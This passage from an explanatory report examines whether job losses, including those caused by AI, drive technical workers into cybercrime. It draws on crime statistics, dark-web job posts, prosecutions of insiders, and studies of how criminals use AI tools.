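Hacking for profit seems to come later in life. ITPro's *The rise of teen hackers ‘makes for a good headline’* describes an analysis by the security company Orange Cyberdefense of 418 police actions announced worldwide between 2021 and mid-2025. People aged 35 to 44 accounted for 37% of cases, those aged 18 to 24 for 21%, and those aged 12 to 17 for fewer than 5%. The most common crime among the 18-to-24s was hacking itself (30%), while among the 35-to-44s it was extortion (22%), followed by malicious software (19%). Police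 are more likely to announce the arrest of an extortion gang than of a schoolboy, so these figures probably exaggerate the average age. Still, they suggest that many people who hack for money are old enough to have careers and mortgages.

Job loss mainly raises crimes that bring in money, but money may not motivate most hackers. Weulen Kranenbarg also surveyed former Dutch suspects for her dissertation. *Cyber-offenders versus traditional offenders*, her summary for the Confederation of European Probation, reports that the hackers almost never gave financial motives. They mostly named curiosity and the wish to learn, and sometimes revenge or anger. Former suspects may be more willing to admit to curiosity than to greed, but if their answers are roughly true, losing a salary would have given most of them little extra reason to hack. We would then expect the weak link with employment in the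 Dutch register, but could infer almost nothing from it about the smaller group who steal data or extort companies for a living. No study has yet measured how that group responds to losing a job.

Contacts may matter as much as motives. In the survey by Bekkers and colleagues, young hackers had more friends who broke the law than other young people did, and more online acquaintances who approved of cybercrime. They also had more self-control, unlike the impulsive offenders that criminology traditionally describes. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of online criminal communities, likewise found that newcomers value the company and shared identity as much as the technical knowledge. A 40-year-old engineer with no such contacts may find it harder to start than his skills suggest. The study nonetheless raises the possibility, without testing it, that mass layoffs will push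 skilled developers into these communities.

### Comparing countries

*Estimating Causes of Cyber Crime* (Al-Suwaidi, Nobanee and Jabeen, 2019) compared yearly cybercrime counts with unemployment and economic growth in ten countries. Unemployment had a statistically significant association with cybercrime in India, the Netherlands, Spain, Canada and Japan, but not in the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Belgium, China or Italy.

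This is very weak evidence. Al-Suwaidi and colleagues report only significance levels, not the size or direction of any effect, so a significant result could mean that cybercrime fell when unemployment rose. They had at most 18 yearly figures for each country, and the figures measure different things, including bank fraud cases, data breaches and complaints on an official website. Recorded cybercrime has grown almost everywhere as more people went online and more victims reported it, so anything else that rose or fell steadily over the same years could appear related to it. They also conclude that cybercrime in the other five countries does not depend on unemployment, but a non-significant result does not prove that there is no effect.

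Al-Suwaidi and colleagues also describe a 2012 study of 132 countries by Alex Kigerl. After controlling for other factors, he found no direct link between unemployment and the amount of spam a country sent. Countries with more internet users sent more spam, and this pattern was strongest where unemployment was high. Kigerl noted that unemployment might motivate offenders, but that unemployed people might also spend more time online.

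The more interesting attempt is by Cho (2016), in *A Crime 2.0*, who asked why technical skill goes into crime in some countries and into business in others. Cho used 2010 data on up to 28 European countries. The measure of cybercrime was the share of city dwellers who had experienced at least one of six problems in the past year, such as a computer virus or card fraud, and the measure of skill was the share of people who had ever created a website. The model lets the effect of skill depend on how well a country enforces contracts, property rights and criminal law:

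effect of skill on cybercrime = a + b × rule-of-law score

Cho found that more skill went with more cybercrime in countries that scored lower for legal institutions, such as Italy (0.38) and Greece (0.61). The link weakened as the score rose and disappeared at about 2, close to the scores of Finland and Sweden. This fits the idea that skilled people turn to crime when honest work is poorly rewarded.

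The results on unemployment itself are much less clear. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 to 34 had no significant effect in the main model. In an extended version, it was associated with more cybercrime in countries where at least 11.3% of people had created a website, and with less cybercrime in the others. That pattern disappeared when Cho added two more terms. Such estimates are bound to be fragile because the models use ten or more explanatory terms but only one year of data from at most 28 countries. The unemployment figures also don't separate engineers from other graduates.

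A deeper problem is that both studies count cybercrime where the victims are. Spam counts have a similar fault, because they record the country of the sending computer, which may have been hijacked. If a laid-off programmer in Spain steals card details from Swedes through a server in the Netherlands, the victims appear in Swedish statistics and the traffic seems to be Dutch, so Spanish unemployment appears to have no effect. Al-Suwaidi and colleagues attribute their Dutch result to something unrelated to Dutch employment, namely the country's fast internet connections, which attract criminals looking for somewhere to launch attacks.

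Cho replies that much of the work is local because fraudsters need to know their victims' language and customs. That is reasonable for some scams but much less so for viruses and stolen card numbers.

### Where skilled people had few good jobs

The World Cybercrime Index, which Miranda Bruce, Jonathan Lusthaus and colleagues published in 2024, instead estimates where offenders are based. The researchers asked 92 experts which countries were the most important sources of five kinds of cybercrime. Russia came first, followed by Ukraine, China, the United States, Nigeria and Romania. The index relies on expert opinion, which may partly follow countries' reputations, but the location of offenders is the right thing to measure.

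Several of these countries fit the idea that hacking flourishes where people have technical skills but few good legal jobs. In his book *Industry of Anonymity* (2018), which draws on interviews with investigators and former offenders, Lusthaus attributes much of Eastern European cybercrime to strong technical education combined with a shortage of well-paid legal jobs. Cho makes a similar argument about Russia, Eastern Europe and China, but calls the evidence anecdotal.

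The United States fits this explanation poorly, because it ranked fourth even though its programmers are among the best paid in the world. The countries of the former Soviet Union lacked good jobs, but their police were also often corrupt or uninterested in crimes against foreigners, so hackers there faced a smaller risk of punishment. In Becker's model, either condition makes crime more attractive, and the region's history cannot show how much each one mattered.

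Romania also shows that a local cybercrime industry need not involve much hacking. The town of Râmnicu Vâlcea became notorious for online auction fraud, in which sellers took payment for goods that did not exist. Lusthaus and Federico Varese did fieldwork there and found that the business depended heavily on people who knew each other in person. Newcomers could learn from neighbours who were already making money from fraud. A programmer laid off in Amsterdam or Seattle may be just as short of work, but would usually have no such neighbours and would face police more willing to act.

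## Criminal job forums and court cases involving technical workers

A laid-off programmer who knows no criminals can still look for criminal work on online forums, where hacking groups advertise for staff and people post their CVs. These posts show that skilled people offer to work for criminals, but not how many of them had lost a job. Prosecutions of technical workers mostly involve people who wanted money while still employed or revenge after losing a job. Journalists and security companies nevertheless often cite both the posts and the prosecutions as evidence that technology layoffs increase cybercrime.

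### Job posts on dark-web forums

The dark web is the part of the internet that people can reach only with special software, which helps hide who and where they are. The Russian security company Kaspersky collected 2,225 job-related posts that appeared on dark-web forums between January 2023 and June 2025. About twice as many appeared in the first quarter of 2024 as in the first quarter of 2023, according to the study's press release, *Dark web attracts laid-off workers, teenagers, and elite talent* (2025). The number in the first quarter of 2025 was about the same as a year earlier.

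CVs made up 55% of the posts and job offers 45%. The press release gives that split for 2025, but Kaspersky's *What does the dark web job market look like in 2025* gives it for the whole period and adds that the number of CVs began to rise at the end of 2023.

The applicants' median age was 24, probably counting only those who gave their age, and many were teenagers, so the typical applicant was not a displaced senior engineer. About 69% named no preferred field and would apparently take any paid work. If CVs were 55% of the posts, only about 380 applicants named a field. The job offers were more specialised. Of these, 17% were for developers, 12% for penetration testers, who probe networks for weaknesses, 11% for money launderers, and 6% for "carders", who steal payment data and turn it into cash.

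Kaspersky attributes the surplus of CVs to global layoffs and an influx of younger people. The timing only partly supports the layoff explanation. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta each announced at least 10,000 job cuts between November 2022 and March 2023, so the quarter Kaspersky uses as its low starting point was one of the worst for technology layoffs. Posts may have risen later because severance pay and savings took months to run out. But many people on these forums live in Russia and neighbouring countries, where cuts at American companies would matter less.

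Some newspapers blamed AI more directly than Kaspersky did. The Khaleej Times headlined its 2025 article *AI layoffs drive technology workers to dark web jobs*, although Kaspersky's summaries of the study give no figure for jobs lost to AI. *Inside the dark web job market*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, reports that applicants increasingly mention earlier work in the criminal economy. It forecasts that their average age and qualifications will rise, partly because of layoffs.

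Posts are also a poor guide to how many people are looking for work and who they are. One person can post the same CV on five forums, and a 16-year-old can claim ten years' experience. Some posts come from swindlers who prey on other criminals, and some may come from undercover police. Nobody knows how many applicants found work or went on to commit a crime. The count also misses people who only answer advertisements, and Kaspersky thinks job seekers answer advertisements more often than they post their own.

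Forum closures make trends even harder to read, and Kaspersky notes that some of the forums it used may no longer be accessible. Suppose three forums carry 100 posts each and an analyst watches two of them. If the third closes and its users move to the other two, the analyst's count rises from 200 to 300 even though there are no new job seekers. Closures can also lower the count if users move to private chats. The numbers in the Kaspersky study are small enough for this to matter. It averages about 220 posts a quarter, so the doubling probably amounts to between 100 and 200 extra posts.

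An earlier Kaspersky study, Securelist's *Come to the dark side*, gives somewhat better evidence that hardship drives people to these forums. It found roughly 200,000 employment-related ads on 155 forums between January 2020 and June 2022. March 2020, as the pandemic spread, had 6% of the ads, the most of any month and nearly twice the monthly average. One applicant wrote that he was in quarantine without cash and ready to cooperate. But job offers also peaked that month, and job seekers posted only 17% of the ads over the whole period. Unemployment among applicants can't directly explain why criminals offered more jobs, although gangs may have expected more people to accept.

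Kaspersky selected the posts differently in the two studies, so the difference between the 17% and the later 55% is not good evidence that far more people now want criminal work. Within the first study, CVs made up 17% of all ads but 26% of a smaller set of 867 ads for IT work, so the share depends a good deal on which posts the researchers include.

Kaspersky also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its press release advises employers to watch the dark web for CVs from former staff and promotes its own dark web monitoring service. This is a reason to trust the counts more than the explanation given for them.

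### Professionals looking for a second income

The Chartered Institute of Information Security (CIISec), a British professional body, looked for people with legitimate careers on dark-web forums. A former police officer who goes by Mark searched the forums for the institute between June and December 2023. He reported three groups of advertisers: experienced security and IT workers, beginners, and a smaller number of people from other fields, such as content writers and a public relations specialist.

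Mark identified the professionals by how they wrote. Some mentioned a current job, and others described themselves in the style of a LinkedIn profile. He may well be good at spotting them after years of undercover work, but nobody appears to have checked whether the advertisers held the jobs they described, and they had an obvious reason to claim professional experience. Computer Weekly's *Cash-strapped cyber pros go rogue on the dark web* refers only to people "claiming" to work for global companies.

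Press coverage shows how uncertain these labels are. Dark Reading's *Broke Cyber Pros Flock to Cybercrime Side Hustles* describes a professional Python programmer who offered to build chatbots for $30 an hour to pay for Christmas presents. Information Age describes a computer science student who offered to build chatbots in Python for £25 an hour, worth about the same. If they are the same person, the programmer Dark Reading called a professional was still a student.

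CIISec published examples of the advertisements but no count, so its review cannot show whether the practice was common or growing. The press release, reproduced in Digitalisation World's *Increase salaries or risk losing workers to cybercrime*, opens with a warning that the industry could lose up to 10% of its workforce to cybercrime, but it later explains that the 10% are people who might leave the profession, whatever they do next. CIISec was using the findings to argue for higher salaries and better conditions in the industry.

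Even if the advertisers were telling the truth, most of the examples are about low pay, not layoffs. One advertiser wanted a "second job", and another wanted money for children's toys. The clearest case of lost work was a voice actor, not a technical worker, who offered to help with fraudulent phone calls. Dark Reading also reports that layoffs in the security industry had mostly affected marketing, sales and administration, while hundreds of thousands of American security jobs were unfilled. The advertisements fit Ehrlich's model of people who combine legal and illegal work better than they fit the idea of specialists turning to crime after losing their jobs.

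### What criminal work pays

The salaries in these posts are ordinary. Kaspersky's first study found more than 160 IT job ads that stated a wage. The median monthly pay was $2,000 for developers, $2,500 for people who break into networks and $1,500 for system administrators. Reverse engineers, who work out how a program functions without having its source code, had the highest median, at $4,000. In the later study, average monthly pay was $2,000 for developers, $4,000 for penetration testers and over $5,000 for reverse engineers.

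Kaspersky found no significant difference between median IT pay on the dark web and in legal work. In one of its examples, a large Russian bank advertised on a dark-web forum for a developer in the city of Samara, offering a proper contract and health insurance. The salary was 125,000 roubles a month plus a yearly bonus of 10%, or about $1,830 a month at the exchange rate Kaspersky used. A developer who chose a criminal job at the median pay over this one would earn less than 10% more and would give up the contract and the insurance.

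Criminal jobs compare much worse with legal work for American developers, who typically earn more than $100,000 a year, or over $8,000 a month. The median criminal job would pay less than a quarter of that. A developer who has been laid off would be comparing it with the next-best legal job instead of the old salary, but even full-time shop work at $15 an hour pays $2,600 a month. Forum wages are low by American standards because the gangs can recruit in countries where $2,000 a month is good money. A laid-off engineer in Seattle would be competing with those recruits, while one in a poorer country with few legal jobs might find the offer attractive.

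Pay for criminal work is also less certain. Kaspersky warns that without a contract, an employer can refuse to pay or can frame the worker for a crime. Ads promising much more than the usual wage were sometimes frauds, including one that offered up to $100,000 a month for work advertised as fully legal.

Skill alone may not be enough to get hired. In *Why Are Developers and Pen Testers Turning to Dark Web Jobs?*, Quinn quotes Kaspersky's later study and reports that criminal employers have introduced tests, stricter experience requirements and security checks to keep out infiltrators. A professional should do well in the tests, but the security checks are probably harder to pass for someone with no criminal contacts to vouch for them.

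Cybercrime work is often dull. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), Ben Collier and colleagues argued that much of it is keeping servers running and answering customers' complaints, and found that boredom and burnout led some people to quit. It might disappoint someone hoping to replace an interesting engineering job, though a person who urgently needs rent money may not care.

These wages leave out the largest earnings. Some ads offered a share of extortion profits on top of a salary, and carders in the later study typically received about 30% of a team's income. Skilled offenders who can carry out a whole attack have little reason to accept $2,000 a month or to post a CV. The forum figures are therefore a better guide to what a newcomer could earn than to what top offenders earn.

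### Security workers who joined ransomware attacks

Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino worked in the cybersecurity industry, Goldberg and Martino for companies that help victims respond to attacks. Between April and December 2023, they attacked several American organisations using ransomware from a criminal group called ALPHV BlackCat, which took 20% of any ransom. One victim paid about $1.2 million. The Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* reports that a judge sentenced Goldberg and Martin to four years each.

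Unemployment does not explain these crimes. Martin joined Martino's company after the conspiracy had begun. At least one of the men seems to have needed the money. CyberScoop reports that, according to court records, Goldberg told the FBI that he had done it to get out of debt and that his share of the ransom was $200,000. The median forum job for a developer would take more than eight years to pay that much. His account fits the evidence that money trouble led American financial advisers to misconduct.

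Martino's part in the scheme depended on his job. He negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of their victims, and BlackCat paid him to reveal how much five of his employer's clients were prepared to pay. The authorities seized $10 million of his assets, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. A third of the one known ransom would account for only a small part of that sum, so he probably made far more by betraying clients than by attacking strangers. A layoff would have ended that income. He received the longest sentence of the three, at 70 months.

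*Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison* (Townsend, 2026) reports a more recent case, in which an infrastructure engineer was sentenced to 32 months for sabotaging his employer's network and demanding 20 bitcoin to spare its servers.

### Revenge on an employer

A dismissed worker who damages a former employer's systems has committed a cybercrime, but has not necessarily started a criminal career. This matters for predicting the effects of layoffs because revenge normally has one target, brings in no money and becomes much harder once the company has closed the worker's accounts. Someone who takes up hacking for a living can attack many strangers for years.

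Tran, Do and colleagues (2024) proposed that layoffs lead to more data breaches, partly through revenge. Their short conference paper, *The Impacts of Layoffs Announcement on Cybersecurity Breaches*, was led by staff at Binghamton University in New York State. The abstract describes an attempt to examine "possible connections" through four established hypotheses and mentions no data or results. Binghamton University called the idea "their theory", but several outlets reported it as a discovery, as in TUN's *Mass Layoffs Linked to Increased Data Breaches, Research Finds*.

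The theory is plausible, but revenge is only one way a layoff could lead to a breach. Tran and colleagues' university also says that stressed and insecure employees take more risks, which could include being careless. A company that lays off part of its security team may also become easier for outsiders to attack. A useful test would compare how the number of breaches changes after layoffs with how it changes over the same period at companies without layoffs, and would separate attacks by former staff from other breaches. *Employee Turnover Troubles* (Mohsin, Soh Noume and colleagues, 2024) sets out to test something similar by following companies over time, but it combines resignations with dismissals. Its abstract describes the test but doesn't give the result.

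Some technical workers do take revenge on a company after losing their jobs. Maxwell Schultz, a contractor in a company's IT department, attacked its network shortly after the company dismissed him in May 2021. He admitted that he did it because he was upset about losing the job. Prosecutors put the losses at more than $862,000, and Schultz received a two-year sentence. He demanded no money, according to the Justice Department's *Former contractor sent to federal prison for hacking employer’s network* (2026).

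Davis Lu, a software developer at an Ohio company, began sabotaging its systems while he still worked there, after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and system access. The sabotage affected thousands of users around the world when the company put him on leave in September 2019. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* reports that the company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars and that Lu was sentenced to four years in prison. Resentment is the obvious motive, though prosecutors do not state one directly. Closing a worker's accounts on the last day would not stop someone like Lu, because the damage begins when the worker expects to lose the job.

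In the case of the twins Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, past crime led to the job loss that preceded their new crimes. They worked for a contractor that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies, and they began destroying government databases within hours of losing their jobs in February 2025. The company had dismissed them because it learned that Sohaib had a criminal record, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Former federal contractor convicted of wiping dozens of US government databases*. CyberScoop reports that both brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to fraud and to conspiring to hack the State Department. Their history makes the case weaker evidence that job loss leads to crime, and the same problem complicates the Norwegian and Dutch records.

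Muneeb also stole login details and used them to get into people's accounts for profit. The Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* records that he pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. A jury separately convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, among other charges.

Cameron Curry's case is the closest of these to an ordinary layoff. He was in his mid-twenties and had worked for about six months as a contract data analyst at Brightly Software, which Siemens owns. According to the Justice Department, he learned on 5 December 2023 that his job would end ten days later. He sent the first threatening email on 11 December, while he was still working there. Help Net Security's *Terminated contract led to $2.5 million cyber extortion scheme* reports that he sent more than 60 over the next six weeks and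 demanded $2.5 million. He obtained $7,540.92 and was sentenced to two years in prison, according to CyberScoop.

Curry wanted money, so his crime was not purely revenge. But he targeted the company that was letting him go, using information he could access through his job, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he tried to extort anyone else. He also started before his last day at work, which doesn't fit the idea that people turn to crime when their savings run out.

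| Defendant | Work when the crime began | Apparent motive | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Goldberg | Employed in incident response | Money, reportedly to pay debts | Various American organisations |
| Kevin Martin | Security worker, hired by Martino's company during the conspiracy | Money | Various American organisations |
| Angelo Martino | Employed as a ransom negotiator | Money | His employer's clients and other organisations |
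| Davis Lu | Employed, in a reduced role | Resentment | His employer |
| Maxwell Schultz | Just dismissed | Anger at the dismissal | His former employer |
| Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter | Just dismissed, with earlier convictions | Retaliation; Muneeb also sought money | Their former employer's government clients; for Muneeb, also individuals |
| Cameron Curry | Contractor under notice | Money, perhaps with resentment | The company ending his contract |

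None of these people is known to have lost a job in a mass layoff and then turned to attacking strangers for money. But a handful of publicised cases can't rule out that others have, because investigators can trace an attack on a former employer much more easily than a laid-off programmer's attack on a company on another continent.

Convictions are also too rare to reveal a modest increase in cybercrime. The Justice Department's computer crime section has secured just over 180 convictions since 2020, or fewer than 30 a year, although other federal prosecutors also bring such cases. If layoffs led 300 American programmers to take up hacking for profit and one in a hundred was eventually convicted, there would be three extra convictions, probably spread over several years, which is too few to notice in the totals.

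## How AI changes the criminal market for technical skill

An AI system that can do a programmer's work for a bank can often do similar work for a criminal group. AI could therefore put skilled people out of work and also reduce what criminals will pay for their skills. Earlier layoffs did not have that second effect. For example, the machines that replaced car plant workers were of no use to burglars. Studies of earlier layoffs therefore cannot show how much a fall in criminal pay would matter.

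### More skilled people, cheaper skills

*The Economics of Hacking* (Hui and Zhou, 2020) treats hacking as a market, in which supply is the amount of hacking people are willing to do for a given return and demand is the amount defenders tolerate because preventing all of it would cost too much. If legitimate jobs get worse, more people are willing to hack, but the return on each attack falls and some of them drop out. Hacking therefore grows by less than the number of people who have lost good jobs. Hui and Zhou also expect technology jobs to keep people out of hacking better than other jobs do, though the Dutch police records gave no clear support for this.

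Similar reasoning applies to the skilled people criminals hire. Suppose that 100 of them each complete one job a month for $2,000, about the usual forum pay for a developer, and that the number willing to do this work rises and falls in proportion to the pay. Layoffs then double the number willing at any given rate. Pay settles where the number of people willing to work equals the number criminals want to hire:

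people hired = jobs criminals want people to do ÷ jobs each person completes

price of a job = monthly pay ÷ jobs each person completes in a month

| What AI does | What criminals do if the price of a job halves | Skilled people hired | Monthly pay | Jobs they complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Want twice as many jobs | 141 | $1,414 | 141 |
| Doubles each person's output | Want four times as many jobs | 200 | $2,000 | 400 |
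| Doubles each person's output | Want about 40% more jobs | 100 | $1,000 | 200 |
| Takes over three-quarters of the jobs | Want twice as many jobs | 71 | $707 | 71, plus those AI does |

In these invented figures, the outcome depends heavily on how much more work criminals want done. If AI doubles each person's output and criminals can profit from much more work at a lower price, they hire everyone the layoffs made available and pay them the old rate. If criminals have little use for more work, pay halves and the number of skilled offenders stays at 100, but each does twice as much. If AI takes over most of the criminal jobs, fewer skilled people work for criminals than before the layoffs, although total harm could still rise.

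The table leaves out two groups. AI might let people who cannot program carry out attacks, which would increase the number of offenders without creating work for displaced programmers. It might also help displaced programmers work alone. Low pay in criminal groups would not deter them, because their decision would depend on how much they expected to make from an attack.

Experts disagree about how many more attacks criminals would carry out if AI made the technical work easier. In workshops for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), some argued that AI could greatly reduce the technical work that takes up most of an attacker's time. Others doubted that established groups would want to attack much more often, because more attacks would draw attention to them.

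AI's effect probably varies with the type of attack. Hui and Zhou distinguish mass attacks, which reach thousands of people at almost no extra cost per victim, from attacks tailored to one target, where each additional target adds to the cost. Mass attacks were already cheap, so AI may make more difference to tailored ones, where a skilled person's time is a large part of the cost.

Some signs suggest that technical work has become cheaper. Since January 2026, many users of the forums studied in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* have reported falling prices for software services and less freelance work. Some discussed taking low-paid manual work to top up their income from fraud. Others finished a program with AI's help but could not make money from it. However, extra job seekers and AI that does their work would both push prices down, so falling prices do not show which part of the argument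 is right.

### Whether AI has helped novices or experts

A displaced engineer who turns to crime is more dangerous if AI mainly helps experts, but their training loses much of its criminal value if AI mainly helps novices.

Government agencies expect AI to help both novice and skilled attackers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged in January 2024 that the benefits would vary with attackers' skill. In a later assessment of the period to 2027, it considered it highly likely that AI tools would enable a wider range of attackers to break into networks. According to a summary by the compliance company ISMS.online, the agency expected ready-made criminal services to help novices, while skilled attackers used AI to find previously unknown flaws. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) likewise concludes that AI lets criminals start more easily and operate on a larger scale.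 These judgements are broad, and the British ones are partly forecasts. They do not show how many people have taken up hacking because of AI.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has more direct evidence because it can see how people try to misuse its products. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on the threat the user posed, the help the model gave and the actual or possible damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

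Users' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of its variation. Guru and colleagues also saw more people of low and middling skill using AI during live attacks, whereas earlier they had mostly used it to prepare. This suggests that novices are catching up with more skilled attackers, but it does not measure how much AI helped them. The score does not show whether an attack succeeded, and the study had no comparison group working without AI. Better detection may also explain part of the rise in risk. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, which could hide a stronger link between skill and danger.

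Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that attackers no longer need advanced skills to carry out sophisticated attacks. It describes individuals running campaigns that would have needed several skilled people a year earlier. In one case, criminals used AI agents to do nearly all the work of stealing data belonging to about 200 organisations.

But several of the people in these cases already had technical training or experience. Two members of a Chinese espionage group were studying computer and communication engineering at university, and one of them had interned at a security company. Another offender had already broken into hotel booking and financial companies. Cases like these are clearer evidence that AI replaces an attacker's colleagues than that it replaces the attacker's own skill. That would reduce hiring by criminal groups, but a displaced engineer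 would also have less need to join one. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they can't show how often this happens.

Evidence from cybercrime forums shows much less benefit to novices. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* draws on 97,895 AI-related discussions from these forums between November 2022 and December 2025, including about 3,200 that researchers read closely. It found that AI coding tools mainly saved time for people who already knew what to ask for and could spot mistakes. Beginners found ready-made criminal software more useful. In a further sample, running to July 2026, many more forum users had begun coding with Claude, but newcomers still complained that they could not get useful results.

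Some researchers argue that a lack of coding skill was never the main obstacle to most cybercrime, because ready-made software was widely available. Offenders also need to organise the work, attract customers and avoid detection. If so, AI that makes programming easier should affect cybercrime less than one would expect from the number of programming jobs at risk.

However, these were open forums, and the most capable groups may work in private. People who find a profitable method also have good reason to keep it secret. The researchers reply that a real breakthrough would normally produce a market in related tools and advice, and they found little sign of such a market for hacking.

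A randomised trial can separate the effect of AI from the abilities people already have. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial that gave 157 people of varying skill a set of security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI tools. The trial found limited evidence that AI improved performance, but it tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken.

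There is fairly strong evidence that AI helps people who already have some technical skill. It is less certain whether AI can turn a complete novice into a capable hacker, and the findings that it does not are the most likely to become outdated as models improve. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have additional safeguards, so its cases do not show what a novice could do with an unrestricted model of that strength.

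### More flaws, and perhaps more legal work

AI also helps people find software flaws so that companies can fix them. More than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck that Clubic reported that month. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

With a stable share of flaws being exploited, the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, from under 700 (1.4% of fewer than 50,000) to 1,400 (1.4% of 100,000). Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports a narrower count by that company's researchers, who found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than the 2025 total.

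Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is changing how quickly vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. Greig adds that exploitation grew mostly because attackers moved quickly against serious flaws that were already public, not because of large numbers of secret ones. But defenders seem to have gained more so far. A VulnCheck researcher cited in Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) said that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

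These counts are a poor measure of the amount of crime. Hui and Zhou cite research finding that, for some software, 5% of the exploited flaws accounted for about 95% of attacks. Public collections of attack code can also mislead. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) found that VulnCheck most often rejected entries because they contained no working attack code, and that AI-written descriptions and placeholders outnumbered actual AI-written code.

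More flaws should create more legitimate work for people who can check and repair software, which is the natural alternative to crime for a displaced programmer. But AI can do some of that work too. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how defenders could use AI to strengthen systems and detect threats. Google's researchers found that the number of newly disclosed flaws slightly more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. If AI also doubled the number of flaws each employee could handle, employers would need only about 6% more staff.

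The flaw counts therefore don't show whether legal demand for security workers has risen. Only figures on hiring and pay could show that, and they would need to separate experienced specialists from newcomers, because even plentiful security jobs would be little help to a web developer if most required years of security experience.

NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* relays the NCSC's view that AI makes attacks easier in the near term but has strong potential to improve defences later. Layoffs could therefore come while attacks are unusually easy, before defenders have caught up.

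Some companies also pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report flaws, which lets people earn money legally from hacking skills without a permanent job. Hui and Zhou cite their own earlier analysis, which found that bounties could draw hackers away from crime at a lower cost than defence and policing alone. But one extortionist in Anthropic's cases claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had also attacked.

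### What criminals need besides skill

A displaced professional may be able to write excellent software but lack access to a company's systems, trustworthy partners and a safe way to spend stolen money. If these are the main obstacles to cybercrime, criminals will have little use for more programmers, however little they charge.

Most professionals lose their inside access when they lose their job, though they may remember how the employer's systems work. Outsiders can steal access or buy it. In one group of cases, Anthropic found that most intrusions began with stolen login details. Experts in the risk-modelling workshops noted that eight brokers accounted for 80% of advertisements selling entry to networks. A newcomer with money could buy from them, but would have to trust a criminal seller.

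Trust may be harder to obtain. Europol describes forums as places where criminals recruit and vet each other, and reports that users are moving to smaller, invitation-only groups. Administrators of criminal marketplaces often disappear with their customers' money. A laid-off engineer cannot easily use AI to gain a reputation in these circles. But AI might reduce the need for one, because someone who uses AI agents instead of human partners has fewer people to trust.

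Criminals still have to launder the money, which means hiding where it came from. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, from February 2018 to January 2026. Of the 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI, 682 were in the hacking community and five were in the laundering community. The laundering community would have had about 33 such posts and comments if its members had mentioned AI as often as people did across all nine communities.

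Few people on Dread seemed to take part in every stage of fraud. Of 50,761 accounts, 71.6% posted about only one stage, such as hacking, forging documents or laundering. Only 89 posted about all three later stages, from false identities to laundering, and at least one earlier stage. These figures probably exaggerate specialisation, because accounts active in only one or two stages typically posted just twice. Mentioning AI doesn't prove that someone used it, and successful launderers may say little in public. Posts about laundering drew more replies than posts about any other stage, which Sundriyal and colleagues attribute to the complexity of the work.

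A displaced professional can start in cybercrime by paying others for some of the skills and contacts they lack. Europol describes services that mix cryptocurrency payments to make them harder to trace, and groups such as BlackCat supply ransomware in return for a share of any ransom. However, the fees and the risk of betrayal reduce the newcomer's gain.

If AI makes programming easy while money laundering remains difficult, a former bank employee who knows how banks identify suspicious payments may be more useful to criminals than a programmer. This is conjecture, but Kaspersky's later study found that criminals already advertise for money launderers.

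## Applying the evidence to workers displaced by AI

By late 2026 AI seems to have put few Americans out of work, but it may be making it harder for young people to get their first job. The studies of crime among men who lost steady jobs may not apply to people who have never been hired.

### What the job figures show

American unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026 because some 178,000 people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million over the year. According to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Anyone who stopped looking for work because AI had taken over their occupation would be counted as having left the labour force, not as unemployed.

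Unemployment in computer and mathematical occupations, which include programmers, rose from 3.1% in March 2025 to 3.9% in March 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but was still below the 4.3% rate for all workers. Among women in these occupations it doubled from 2.5% to 5.0%, while among men it rose only from 3.3% to 3.6%. Monthly figures for such small groups vary a lot. The Bureau also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so the figures leave out a computer science graduate who has never worked as a programmer.

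Demand for experienced technical staff seems to have recovered since then. CompTIA's *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026), published in early December, reports that hiring activity was well above the previous year's level, and in October CompTIA (2026) reported the strongest employer demand in three years. CompTIA trains and certifies technology workers, so it has an interest in reporting strong demand.

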